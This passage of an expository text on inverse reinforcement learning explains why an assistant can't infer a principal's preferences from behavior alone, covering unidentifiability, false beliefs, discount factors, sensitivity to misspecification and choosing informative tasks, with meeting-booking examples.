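| Prefers afternoons, half attentive, with a strong habit | −1 | 0.5 | 1.9 |

If the observer can rule out habit, 9 a.m. must have the higher value, because k can't be negative. The observer still can't tell how much higher, as with the unknown noise scale earlier.

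### Every reward fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study the problem in a very general form. They use the word planner for whatever turns a person's reward function R into a policy π, including the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. If p is the planner, then p(R) = π. The observer wants R but sees only π. To separate the problem from a lack of data, Armstrong and Mindermann let the observer know the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never came up. Their argument then runs as follows:

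1. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy.
2. The observer therefore needs another way to choose among planner-reward pairs, and the obvious one is to prefer simple pairs.
3. Some pairs with useless or harmful rewards are about as simple as the simplest pair that fits.
4. The pair that people would consider reasonable is more complicated than the useless ones.
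5. So an observer who relies on simplicity won't settle on the reasonable pair.

The opening claim holds because a planner can ignore the reward and always output the observed policy. For the claim about simple pairs, Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any program that produces a fitting pair needs only a few more instructions to produce the policy, by applying the planner to the reward. A few further instructions turn the policy into any of the first three pairs in the next table, so none of these pairs can be much more complex than the simplest fitting pair.

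| Planner | Reward | What it implies about someone who always books 9 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the observed policy, whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Books by habit and wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each observed action, 0 for others | Wants exactly the bookings made, each for its own sake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each observed action, 0 for others | Dislikes every booking made and always picks the worst action |
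| The reasonable planner, with the sign of its input reversed | The reasonable reward, with its sign reversed | Wants the opposite and always errs |

The pair in the last row reverses two signs in the reasonable pair, and the two changes cancel. Suppose the reasonable account is that the principal likes mornings and gets them, except when too tired to check the calendar. The reversed account is that the principal likes afternoons and carefully picks the worst slot, except when too tired to find it. Both accounts predict the same bookings in every possible situation, so watching the principal in more situations can't show which is right, but an assistant that believed the reversed account would book afternoons.

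The possible harm is large. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and co-authors about an agent that can't narrow down the reward at all. Whatever this agent does, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half the maximum possible.

The first row of the table is plausible for a principal who matches the default out of habit. Someone who books 9 a.m. without thinking follows a rule that ignores what they want, so their preference could be anything. An observer who excluded every planner that ignores preferences would also exclude the correct explanation of habitual behavior.

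### Is the reasonable explanation really more complicated?

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the useless pairs are simple, but they only conjecture that the reasonable pair is more complicated. Their reasons for the conjecture vary in strength.

Human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair of planner and goals has to specify the size of every such bias. But the biases also show up in people's behavior, so every pair that fits the behavior must be complicated. It's unclear whether the reasonable pair needs anything beyond the shortest description of the behavior. If people act by pursuing goals with a flawed planner, that pair might be the shortest description, and the useless pairs would be slightly longer.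 Philosophers and economists have long failed to find a simple rule for separating goals from errors, but this doesn't settle the question either, because a short description can be very hard to find.

Disagreement about what counts as an error is better evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which judgments of rationality differed between cultures and between people in the same culture, and changed after a person heard an argument. If two people know everything a third person would do and still disagree about which of those acts would be mistakes, at least one of them is relying on something other than the behavior.

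This argument doesn't undermine physics, where simplicity is useful even though a "law" that lists every event in history also fits the data. Physicists mainly want predictions, but the assistant needs to know which part of the pair to serve and which to correct. Predicting behavior can't settle that, because all of these pairs predict the same behavior.

The reversed pair is a problem whether or not the conjecture is true, although favoring simpler explanations might help a little. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit, so if the reversed account were ten bits longer, it would be about a thousand times less likely. Armstrong and Mindermann show only that the two accounts are close in length, which leaves room for such a gap. But which account is shorter depends on the programming language, and observing more behavior wouldn't change the odds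 between them. Excluding the pairs in the table wouldn't be enough either, because an explanation can use one of them in some situations and another elsewhere. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that penalizing slow programs doesn't make the simplicity approach work.

### Assuming that people sometimes choose well

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply them. The noise model makes one such assumption, that people choose better actions more often. This rules out the reversed pair, but it also leads the observer to count every habit as a preference. A more cautious observer might trust only choices that the principal made when rested and with a lot at stake. This reduces the influence of habit, but the observer must already know when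 people choose well.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data, assuming that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. That isn't enough, because a person who minimizes the negative of the true reward in every task also plans consistently. They therefore also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. In simulated navigation tasks, learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network only approximated the planner, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit of learning it.

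An assistant could apply the known-reward version to train tickets. Given two otherwise identical tickets, nearly everyone wants the cheaper one. If the principal often buys whichever is listed first, the assistant can give less weight to 9 a.m. meeting bookings that were also listed first. This assumes that the habit carries over from tickets to meetings.

Assuming that the principal is close to optimal works badly when the assistant and the principal make the same mistake. If the assistant wrongly considers 9 a.m. the best slot and the principal books 9 a.m., the booking will appear to confirm both that the slot is best and that the principal is close to optimal.

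An observer who assumes less about a person's competence can learn less about their preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning, and assumes only that their choices become nearly as good, on average, as the best available. In general, the observer can then learn the person's preferred action in each state but nothing about how they rank the other actions.

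### Speech, regret and language models

The assistant could also ask the principal what they prefer. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) points out that reliable statements of preference can distinguish between explanations that fit the same passive records.

It is hard to know whether the statements are reliable. Talking is also behavior, so the reversed account can explain it with a planner that makes the principal always say the opposite of what they want. Believing the principal requires assuming that they are sincere and know what they want. Sincerity is usually a safe assumption, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions. A principal who books by habit may also say "I'm a morning person" because they have noticed their own bookings, in which case the statement provides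 no evidence beyond what is already in the calendar.

Regret, in the everyday sense, seems to be more direct evidence of mistakes. If the principal says after a meeting, "I wish we had done this in the afternoon," the booking was probably wrong. This inference assumes that people judge better in hindsight and that the principal regrets the choice, not just a meeting that went badly. Regret is also unlikely to reveal an error the principal shares with the assistant. If both always choose mornings, the principal has no afternoon meetings to compare them with.

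Armstrong later suggested, in *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*, that the missing assumptions can be found in human writing. He was responding to an objection from Stuart Russell, who cited Garry Kasparov's 1997 win against the chess computer Deep Blue. Russell argued that it would be ridiculous to think Kasparov was trying to lose and failed. Armstrong agreed, but replied that he had tried to lose to his young daughter and sometimes failed. People use context to tell these cases apart, and language models are trained on a great deal of text about such contexts.

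Armstrong told GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, that Kasparov had made a poor move while playing for $700,000, and asked whether Kasparov wanted to win. The model answered that he definitely did. When the opponent was Kasparov's young daughter, whom he wanted to encourage, it answered that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game. These few prompts illustrate the idea but don't test how accurate such judgments are. A later section covers experiments on what language models infer from ambiguous behavior.

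The proposal assumes that the judgments in the training text are sound and apply to this principal. Armstrong adds that the model works from descriptions, so its words must refer to the right things in the world. For example, a description of the calendar that omits the afternoon course would mislead any reader. One commenter found that a version of GPT-3 not trained on human feedback gave mostly unhelpful answers to the same questions, so the judgments may partly reflect the people who gave the feedback.

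When the same model supplies both the assistant's default and its view of what sensible people want, the assistant will probably judge that a principal who matches the default chose well. If the default is based on a common misconception, such as that everyone thinks best in the morning, that judgment may be based on it too.

### When a false belief looks like a preference

People's choices depend on what they expect to happen as well as on what they want. Suppose the principal values a completed morning meeting at 1 and a completed afternoon meeting at 1.5, but believes that colleagues cancel half of afternoon meetings and a tenth of morning ones. The expected value to the principal is then 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the morning slot and 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 for the afternoon slot, so the principal leans toward mornings.

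If colleagues cancel a tenth of both kinds of meeting, an observer who assumes that the principal knows this will attribute the 0.15 gap to taste and conclude that a completed morning meeting is worth 0.17 more than an afternoon one, when it is really worth 0.5 less. The choices depend only on the product of believed probability and value, so a lower belief can always offset a higher value.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a poker example in which two explanations of the same action imply opposite goals. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat Alice's hand, but her opponent Bob is betting confidently. She matches his bet. She may want the money and expect to win because the odds favor her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the winning cards. Seeing the procedure in her head could show which explanation is right, but only if we knew what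 its parts represented.

Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier. If an assistant's model of the student leaves out false beliefs, the assistant has to explain the missed deadline by the student's preferences. If the model allows only for impatience, the assistant might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and might delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

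Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that people's beliefs are correct, which is called rational expectations. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that when a model omits relevant circumstances, the inferred reward can include the effects of people's beliefs and constraints.

An assistant can easily share its principal's false belief. If both learned about cancellations from the same old calendar, both will favor mornings for the same wrong reason, and their agreement will look like shared taste. Telling the principal the true cancellation rate would help distinguish the two. The principal in the example would then value mornings at 0.9 and afternoons at 1.35 and start to prefer afternoons, whereas a principal who already knew the rate would not change. But the assistant must first learn the true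 rate, which requires some afternoon meetings.

### How to measure patience

The discount factor γ raises the same kind of difficulty. Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that, without further restrictions, for any discount factor there is some reward that reproduces the observed choices (as reported in Abbring and Daljord, 2018, *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*). In the last section, the principal stayed on 80 percent of the days that began at home and 50 percent of those that began at the office. If staying has a reward of zero, both rows below fit this record exactly.

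| Discount factor | Reward for going to the office | Reward for going home |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −5.6 | 4.2 |

The principal may mildly dislike going to the office and not think about tomorrow, or may strongly dislike the trip but look forward to coming home. Researchers usually pick a plausible discount factor, such as 0.95, and use it to estimate the rewards.

Estimating patience instead requires something that changes the future but not today's reward. Suppose the principal decides each Thursday whether to prepare slides for a Friday meeting, which is either with clients or with the principal's own team. The slides take the same effort to prepare for either audience, but they matter more to clients. On Friday the principal can still cancel the meeting. We assume that canceling is always worth zero and that nothing after Friday counts.

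Under the noise model, the value of being in a situation on Friday is then minus the logarithm of the probability of canceling. Suppose the principal cancels client meetings 50 percent of the time without slides and 10 percent with them, so the slides add log(0.5/0.1), or 1.61. For team meetings the rates are 50 and 40 percent, and the slides add only 0.22. If the principal prepares before 60 percent of client meetings and 30 percent of team meetings, the log-odds of preparing differ by 1.25. The effort is the same in both cases and cancels out, which leaves

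1.25 = γ × (1.61 − 0.22),

so γ is about 0.9. A principal who ignored the future would prepare equally often for both.

Magnac and Thesmar also used a restriction of this kind, but they applied it to a quantity that combines today's reward with part of the future. Their restriction yields a single discount factor, though Abbring and Daljord consider it hard to interpret or justify in practice. Abbring and Daljord restrict today's reward directly, as in the slides example. If the future continues indefinitely, this narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values, leaving aside values very close to 1. In one of their examples, 0.34 and 0.95 fit the same data exactly. This can happen because an impatient person who faces large differences in future value can respond as strongly as a patient person who faces small ones, and the size of those differences itself depends on the discount factor.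 When the consequences of a choice disappear after one step, as in the slides example, only one value fits. The restriction is also testable, because some patterns of choice fit no discount factor.

Abbring and Daljord discuss a study of Americans with Medicare drug insurance, who paid 25 percent of their drug costs until the year's total reached $2,510, and then paid the full price for a while. Below that threshold, a patient's distance from it affects future prices but not the current price. Given this restriction, if patients buy less as they near the threshold late in the year, they must be thinking about the higher price to come. Many people also give the present extra weight over all later times. A model of this has two discount factors, and *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that identifying both requires at least two such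 restrictions.

Habit can make a principal look impatient. If the principal prepares on 45 percent of Thursdays regardless of the meeting, the estimate of the discount factor γ is zero, even if tomorrow matters a lot to them. The estimate would also be zero if the assistant reserved time for slides every week and the principal accepted it. A false belief also distorts the estimate. If the principal has a discount factor of 0.9 but thinks on Thursday that the slides make only half as much difference as they really do, the estimate is 0.45. An assistant with the same false belief would prepare just as often.

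### How far a small error can distort the reward

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so we need to know how much errors in the model can distort the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, compare rewards by how they rank policies. Their measure is 0 if two rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 if the rankings are opposite, and about 0.5 if they are nearly unrelated. A wrong noise scale causes no error by this measure. But if the observer's discount factor or model of the dynamics is even slightly wrong, the error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5.

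The reason involves potential shaping, which leaves behavior unchanged only for the discount factor it was designed for. Suppose the principal can decline an offer and get nothing, or accept it, gaining 94.5 today and losing 100 tomorrow. With a discount factor of 0.94, accepting is worth 94.5 − 94 = 0.5. An observer who assumes 0.95 can explain the principal's choices only with a loss of 98.9 tomorrow. This error of about 1 percent affects predictions. If the loss came a day later and the offer gave 88.8 today, accepting would be worth 0.4 to the principal, but the observer would value it at −0.5 and advise against it. By following that advice, the principal would forgo 0.4, which is small compared with 100 but is the entire gain available from the choice.

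Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They prove that the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the divergence between the assumed and the actual behavior, provided that the behavior responds to the reward in a regular way. For example, making chocolate more rewarding must never lead someone who already prefers chocolate to switch to vanilla. They also prove that when actions vary continuously, a demonstrator can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model and still cause a very large error in the inferred reward. But this demonstrator has to deviate at exactly the actions in the data, which they consider unlikely in practice.

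Experiments by Hong and colleagues support this. In simulated navigation tasks, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually as the demonstrators became more short-sighted or more overconfident about their control. They also collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash early. The estimate of the pad's location steadily improved as the assumed model of the player moved from near-perfect play toward the way people actually played.

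The two papers' results are compatible because they address different questions. Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify the reward, and each of their experiments had only one unknown number, such as the location of the pad, which excludes the potentials behind Skalse and Abate's result. They also measure error in the reward's parameters, so estimating a parameter as 98.9 instead of 100 would count as a small error. Skalse and Abate consider the worst case over all rewards, and they acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results. Learning one number about a principal with a roughly correct model therefore seems reasonable, but learning an unrestricted reward and then using it in new conditions is much riskier.

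An assistant that learns only one number can still get its sign wrong if it ignores habit. Suppose the principal automatically books 9 a.m. for 60 percent of meetings and deliberately chooses the time for the rest. The noise model treats every booking as deliberate.

| 9 a.m. share when the principal thinks | 9 a.m. share overall | True log-odds | Log-odds inferred by the noise model |
|---|---|---|---|
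| 75% | 90% | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 80% | 0 | 1.4 |
| 25% | 70% | −1.1 | 0.8 |

In the last row, an assistant that estimated automatic bookings at only 30 percent would infer log-odds of 0.3, which still has the wrong sign. With an estimate of 50 percent, it would infer −0.4, which has the right sign but is too small. Better models of the principal's habits would thus gradually reduce the error, as in the experiments by Hong and colleagues.

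A false belief that the assistant and the principal share is harder to correct in this way. If the assistant assumes that the principal believes what it does, it will be right and will infer the principal's tastes correctly. But it will keep booking mornings to avoid cancellations that rarely happen, and because its model predicts the principal's choices well, it will have no reason to look for a mistake.

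## Changing the task to tell preferences apart

An assistant that already predicts its principal's choices well will learn little from more choices of the same kind. It can learn more by changing the situation in which the principal chooses, but only if the remaining explanations predict different behavior there. Bayes' rule makes this exact. If A and B are two explanations, each new choice changes the odds between them as follows:

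odds of A over B after the choice = odds before × (probability of the choice under A)/(probability of the choice under B).

When A and B predict the same behavior in a task, the fraction is 1 whatever the principal does. Each repetition multiplies the odds by 1, so even ten thousand repetitions leave them unchanged.

In the home-and-office example, a zero reward predicted the same behavior as a reward that works like a refundable deposit, charging 9 for going to the office and paying 1 for each day there and 10 for leaving. Suppose now that the trains from home become unreliable. A principal who sets out reaches the office half the time and otherwise ends up back at home. Under the zero reward this makes no difference, since every plan is still worth 0. Under the deposit reward, the principal pays the 9 for setting out whether or not they arrive. Being at the office is still worth 10, so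 setting out is worth

−9 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) = −4.5,

while staying at home is worth 0. A principal who chooses without noise would therefore stay. With the usual noise, the principal would set out on 2.3 percent of days, compared with 50 percent under the zero reward. Five days at home in a row would favor the deposit reward by 28 to 1, and a single attempt to leave would favor the zero reward by 21 to 1.

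### Choosing any environment

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) considers an observer with complete freedom to change the environment, and distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity. Ambiguity is representational if two sets of rewards lead to the same behavior in every possible environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four places are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because only the units and the starting point differ. Ambiguity is experimental if the two sets would lead to different behavior in some environment, such as the one with unreliable trains.

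Amin and Singh show that an observer can remove all the experimental ambiguity with few experiments. They assume that the reward depends only on the state, that the person never makes a mistake, and that the observer sees what the person would do in every state. The observer first finds the best state by pairing the states. In each pair, the person can either stay forever or switch to the other state. A single environment can contain all the pairs at once, so each experiment halves the number of candidates. The observer finds the worst state in the same way.

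In every other state, the person then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. If the person takes the gamble, the observer lowers the chance of the best state in the next experiment. If the person stays, the observer raises it. The chance at which the person switches gives the state's reward on a scale from worst to best. One environment can again test all the states together. Finding every reward to within a hundredth of the scale takes about 12 experiments with eight states and about 26 with a thousand, because the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision.

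No assistant can build such environments for its principal. The result also excludes someone whose reward is the same everywhere. A constant reward fits any behavior, so no series of these experiments can rule out indifference, one of the main explanations for behavior that resembles a default.

Adding a known disadvantage to one option solves this problem. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) models a person's reward in each task as the sum of a fixed part, which the agent wants to learn, and a task-specific part, which the agent already knows. A person with no other preference will choose the option with the higher known reward. In the earlier calendar example, the known part is travel time, and a morning meeting was worth between 15 and 40 extra minutes of travel to the principal. If the assistant next finds a meeting where the morning slot takes 27.5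 extra minutes, the principal's choice will halve that range. After five such choices, the range is less than a minute wide.

Amin and colleagues also study an agent that has to take tasks as they come, as an assistant usually does. The agent keeps a set of possible rewards and acts on the one at the set's center. Whenever the person objects and demonstrates something better, the agent discards roughly the half of the set that conflicts with the demonstration. With *d* unknown numbers and a tolerance of ε, it makes at most on the order of *d*² log(*d*/ε) mistakes, whatever the sequence of tasks. But it may never learn the reward, because if the same task repeats, it can copy the first demonstration and learn nothing more.

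The bound counts only mistakes the person objects to. Amin and colleagues argue that an unnoticed mistake should not count, but a principal who accepts every draft would never object, so a perfect score would mean little.

### When two environments are enough

People's choices are noisy, and their rewards can depend on actions as well as states. For this case, Cao and colleagues prove that two environments can be enough. Each environment gives its own formula for the reward in terms of the observed policy π and the unknown value V of each state. If the reward is the same in both, the formulas must agree for every action in every state:

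log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s′)] = log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s′)].

The observer knows everything except V₁ and V₂. With n states and k actions, there are nk equations in 2n unknowns. Adding a constant to the reward never affects behavior, so the equations can't determine that constant. Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if the constant is the only thing the equations leave undetermined. In that case, either no reward fits the behavior in both environments or the behavior determines the reward up to a constant.

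*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this definition into a test that a computer can run. The observer puts the coefficients of the unknown values into a matrix, with one row for each action in each state. The rank is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1. The matrix depends only on the dynamics and the discount factors, so an assistant can check a proposed change before imposing it on anyone.

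For the reliable and unreliable trains, n is 2 and the rank has to be 3. Each entry below is 0.9 times the chance of ending up in that column's place, subtracted from 1 if the principal is already there and from 0 otherwise. (The columns for the unreliable trains should strictly have the opposite signs, but that doesn't affect the rank.)

| Action | Home, reliable | Office, reliable | Home, unreliable | Office, unreliable |
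|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Stay at the office | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Leave home | 1 | −0.9 | 0.55 | −0.45 |
| Leave the office | −0.9 | 1 | −0.9 | 1 |

The last row equals 10 times the second row minus 9 times the first. The first three rows are independent, so the rank is 3 and the matrix passes. One period of unreliable trains therefore separates deposits of every size, not just these two rewards.

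Now suppose the principal chooses each day between cycling and taking the bus, and the states are dry and wet days. In one season half the days are wet, and in another 80 percent are.

| Action | Dry, first season | Wet, first season | Dry, second season | Wet, second season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle on a dry day | 0.55 | −0.45 | 0.82 | −0.72 |
| Cycle on a wet day | −0.45 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.28 |
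| Take the bus on a dry day | 0.55 | −0.45 | 0.82 | −0.72 |
| Take the bus on a wet day | −0.45 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.28 |

The rows for the bus repeat the rows for cycling because the principal's choice doesn't affect tomorrow's weather. The rank is 2, so the matrix fails. We can learn from the record how much the principal prefers the bus when it rains, but not how much they dislike rain itself. Rolland and colleagues prove that if some part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the person's actions, no number of such environments can identify the reward. Weather, market prices and other people's holidays all change this way, so the matrix may rarely pass in ordinary working life.

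Changing the discount factor can also be enough. The assistant can't adjust the principal's patience, but an uncertain end date has a similar effect. If the arrangement had a 50% chance of ending each night, and nothing afterwards counted, tomorrow's reward would be weighted by 0.45 instead of 0.9. Under the deposit reward, setting out from home would then be worth −9 + 0.45 × 10, again −4.5. According to Rolland and colleagues, two discount factors identify the reward in an unchanged environment only if the actions lead to sufficiently different places. Staying and moving meet this condition, but cycling and taking the bus in the weather example don't.

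### How different the environments must be

An environment can pass the rank test and still barely help to tell preferences apart. If 95 percent of trips from home succeed, the matrix has rank 3, but a principal with the deposit reward sets out on 44 percent of days instead of 50, a difference that is hard to notice. Cao and colleagues warn that in such cases small errors in the estimated policies or dynamics can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

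*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) measures the difference between two environments as an angle. In each environment, the changes to the reward that leave behavior the same form a flat surface, like a line or a plane. Adding a constant to the reward never changes behavior, so the two surfaces always share that direction, and the first angle between them is zero. The paper therefore uses the second angle, between the closest remaining directions, and proves that the larger it is, the better a reward learned from both environments transfers to a new one.

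The next table gives the second angle between the original train service and several alternatives. The last column shows how many choices at home the observer needs before the average log-odds in favor of the deposit reward reach log 20, if that reward is the true one.

| Train service | Second angle | Sets out from home | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0° | 50% | no number is enough |
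| 95% of trips from home succeed | 1° | 44% | 365 |
| 50% of trips from home succeed | 12° | 2.3% | 5 |
| No trains in either direction | 42° | 0.01% | 4 |

The complete strike is the most informative because only the immediate rewards then matter, so the observer sees them without any influence from future rewards.

The observer also needs to know the dynamics accurately. In the weather example, someone who estimated the chance of rain separately for days after cycling and days after taking the bus would get slightly different numbers by accident, so the rows would no longer match exactly and the matrix would appear to pass. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a stricter test for estimated dynamics, in which the estimated matrix must exceed the passing threshold by a margin that grows with the estimation error.

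### Predicting behavior with an ambiguous reward

The assistant may not need the matrix to pass. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward that fits the person's behavior in two environments also gives the right behavior in a third exactly when observing the person in the third would add no information about the reward. To check this, the observer builds a larger matrix that includes the third environment. The rank of the larger matrix minus n must equal the rank of the original.

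In the weather example, the original rank is 2. Adding a third season with another chance of rain gives a rank of 4, and 4 − 2 = 2, so the condition holds. The assistant can predict when the principal will cycle in any season without knowing how much they dislike rain. If the third season includes a trip that guarantees a dry day tomorrow, the rank is 5, and 5 − 2 = 3. The condition fails because whether the principal would take the trip depends on how much they dislike rain, which can't be determined from the earlier record.

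Rolland and colleagues also tested the condition in simulations. In one, an agent crossed a grid while wind pushed it. Records from four wind patterns did not determine the reward, and more patterns added no information. But a policy trained on the recovered reward matched the best policy under a wind pattern the observer had never seen. In another, a firm chose how much to invest while its productivity fluctuated for outside reasons. The matrix had a rank of 552, below the 799 needed to determine the reward, but the firm's behavior still carried over to an environment with much larger fluctuations. When the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, the records determined all three weights.

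### Teaching a reward across environments

A principal who wants the assistant to learn can also choose the environments. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a teacher who knows the true reward and wants to convey it efficiently by demonstrating, comparing two courses of action, correcting the learner or stopping it. Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback of all these kinds in one environment can fail to rule out a wrong reward. This happens when another environment allows differences between outcomes that nothing in the first could produce. One can then add a term to the true reward that makes no difference in the first environment but changes what is best in the second. For example, explaining every detail of a commute doesn't show the assistant what the principal likes to eat.

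The best kind of feedback depends on how much of it there is. When Larian and colleagues allowed five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed down the reward most, because each one shows that an action is at least as good as all its alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed it down most, because they can also rank two inferior options. An assistant that has watched its principal for years already has plenty of demonstrations, so it would probably learn more from a few comparisons than from more demonstrations.

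Their teaching method repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most new constraints on the reward, until no environment adds any, and then picks feedback within the chosen environments. In tests on small grids with a shared reward, the learned rewards led to perfect behavior on grids not used in teaching, for every kind of feedback. Feedback picked at random with the same budget did clearly worse. With demonstrations, the method used an average of 4.3 grids and random picking used 5.2, so the method did better by choosing more useful grids and feedback, not by using more grids. The teachers in these experiments were simulated and never made mistakes. An assistant could not run the method itself because the method requires the true reward as an input.

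### Choosing the next task

An assistant that doesn't know the reward can instead compare what its candidate explanations predict. Suppose the afternoon course has ended and the assistant considers the four explanations in the table equally likely. The percentages are assumptions about how often the principal would book 9 a.m. in each task.

| Task | Likes mornings | Habit of 9 a.m. | Takes the first slot listed | Prefers afternoons | Expected gain |
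|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only mornings free | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both free, 9 a.m. listed first | 95% | 95% | 95% | 5% | 0.56 bits |
| Both free, 3 p.m. listed first | 95% | 95% | 5% | 5% | 0.71 bits |
| Same, but 9 a.m. takes 10 minutes' extra travel | 95% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.56 bits |

The last column measures the expected disagreement between the explanations. Write H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) for the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability p. The expected gain is

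H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction).

It is zero when all the explanations predict the same thing and largest when they make confident predictions that conflict. The assistant then proceeds as follows:

1. List the candidate explanations, with a probability for each.
2. Work out what each one predicts in every feasible task.
3. Run the task with the largest expected gain.
4. Update the probabilities with Bayes' rule.
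5. Stop when the remaining candidates agree on the decisions that matter, and otherwise go back to step 2.

Here the assistant would start by listing 3 p.m. first. Suppose the principal still books 9 a.m. The probability is then 47.5 percent that the principal likes mornings, 47.5 percent that the principal has a habit, and 2.5 percent for each of the other two explanations. Repeating this task would give the assistant only 0.17 bits of information, while the task with extra travel would give it 0.71. If the principal gives up 9 a.m. to avoid the travel, the probability of a habit rises to 86 percent, and each of the other explanations has a probability of 4.5 percent.

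The assistant doesn't know for certain why the principal books mornings. But when the colleague abroad proposes 3 p.m., the assistant should accept under three of the four explanations, which have a combined probability of more than 95 percent. If this is the only decision it has to make, the assistant can stop experimenting. To decide whether to also start offering afternoons unprompted, it would need another task that separates a habit from a preference for afternoons.

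Some tasks should have a default that differs from what the principal might want. For example, if the assistant defaults to 3 p.m. for meetings with one overseas office, the principal's response can help distinguish a preference for mornings from a habit of going along with the assistant. Randomizing the assistant's drafts creates such cases deliberately, and varying the options it offers can separate its own preferences from the principal's. An assistant that ran only its usual tasks would tend to miss all of these cases.

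Choosing the most informative task at each step can miss a better combination of tasks. Amin and Singh prove that a similar rule, which picks the environment guaranteed to eliminate the largest share of the possible rewards, needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible plan. They tested an approximate version on a simulated agent in a ten-by-ten maze, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. The observer could change the maze only by adding or removing walls. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any square's reward was 0.27 with this rule and 0.97 with the better of two random methods. With a single maze, the error was above 5 even for the best combination of maze and method.

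Other researchers have used different criteria to choose the environment. Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the one where the current estimate of the reward is likely to perform worst. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the one that provides the most information in the directions where the estimate is still weak. Their method first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate. They prove that after this, the loss in the worst environment shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments are available.

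In a test with 100 random mazes, a version without the initial cycle needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as 100 spread evenly over the mazes. The guarantee therefore seems too conservative about the initial cycle. Choosing between environments brought no benefit when they all revealed the same information.

The method often picked mazes that were impossible to solve. With every goal walled off but plenty of room to walk around, the simulated expert wandered at random. This showed that none of the squares it could reach was better than any other, which is hard to see when the expert is heading for a goal. The train strike is informative for a similar reason. An assistant looking for useful tasks should also consider ones in which the principal can't succeed.

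All these experiments used simulated people who behaved as the observer assumed. If the true explanation is missing from the assistant's list, the procedure will choose a wrong one, perhaps with great confidence. The assistant should also check whether the leading explanation predicted the choices well, not just better than the others. Even then, changing the task cannot rule out the reversed account from the previous section, in which the person wants the opposite of what their choices suggest and always errs.

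### Do the assumptions hold?

Combining evidence from two tasks makes sense only if the principal wants the same things in both. Amin and colleagues treat health, financial security and moral principles as the stable part of a person's reward, shared across all tasks. Tastes in meeting times are probably less stable. If a principal starts staying at home when the trains become unreliable, the reason might be a new baby rather than the trains.

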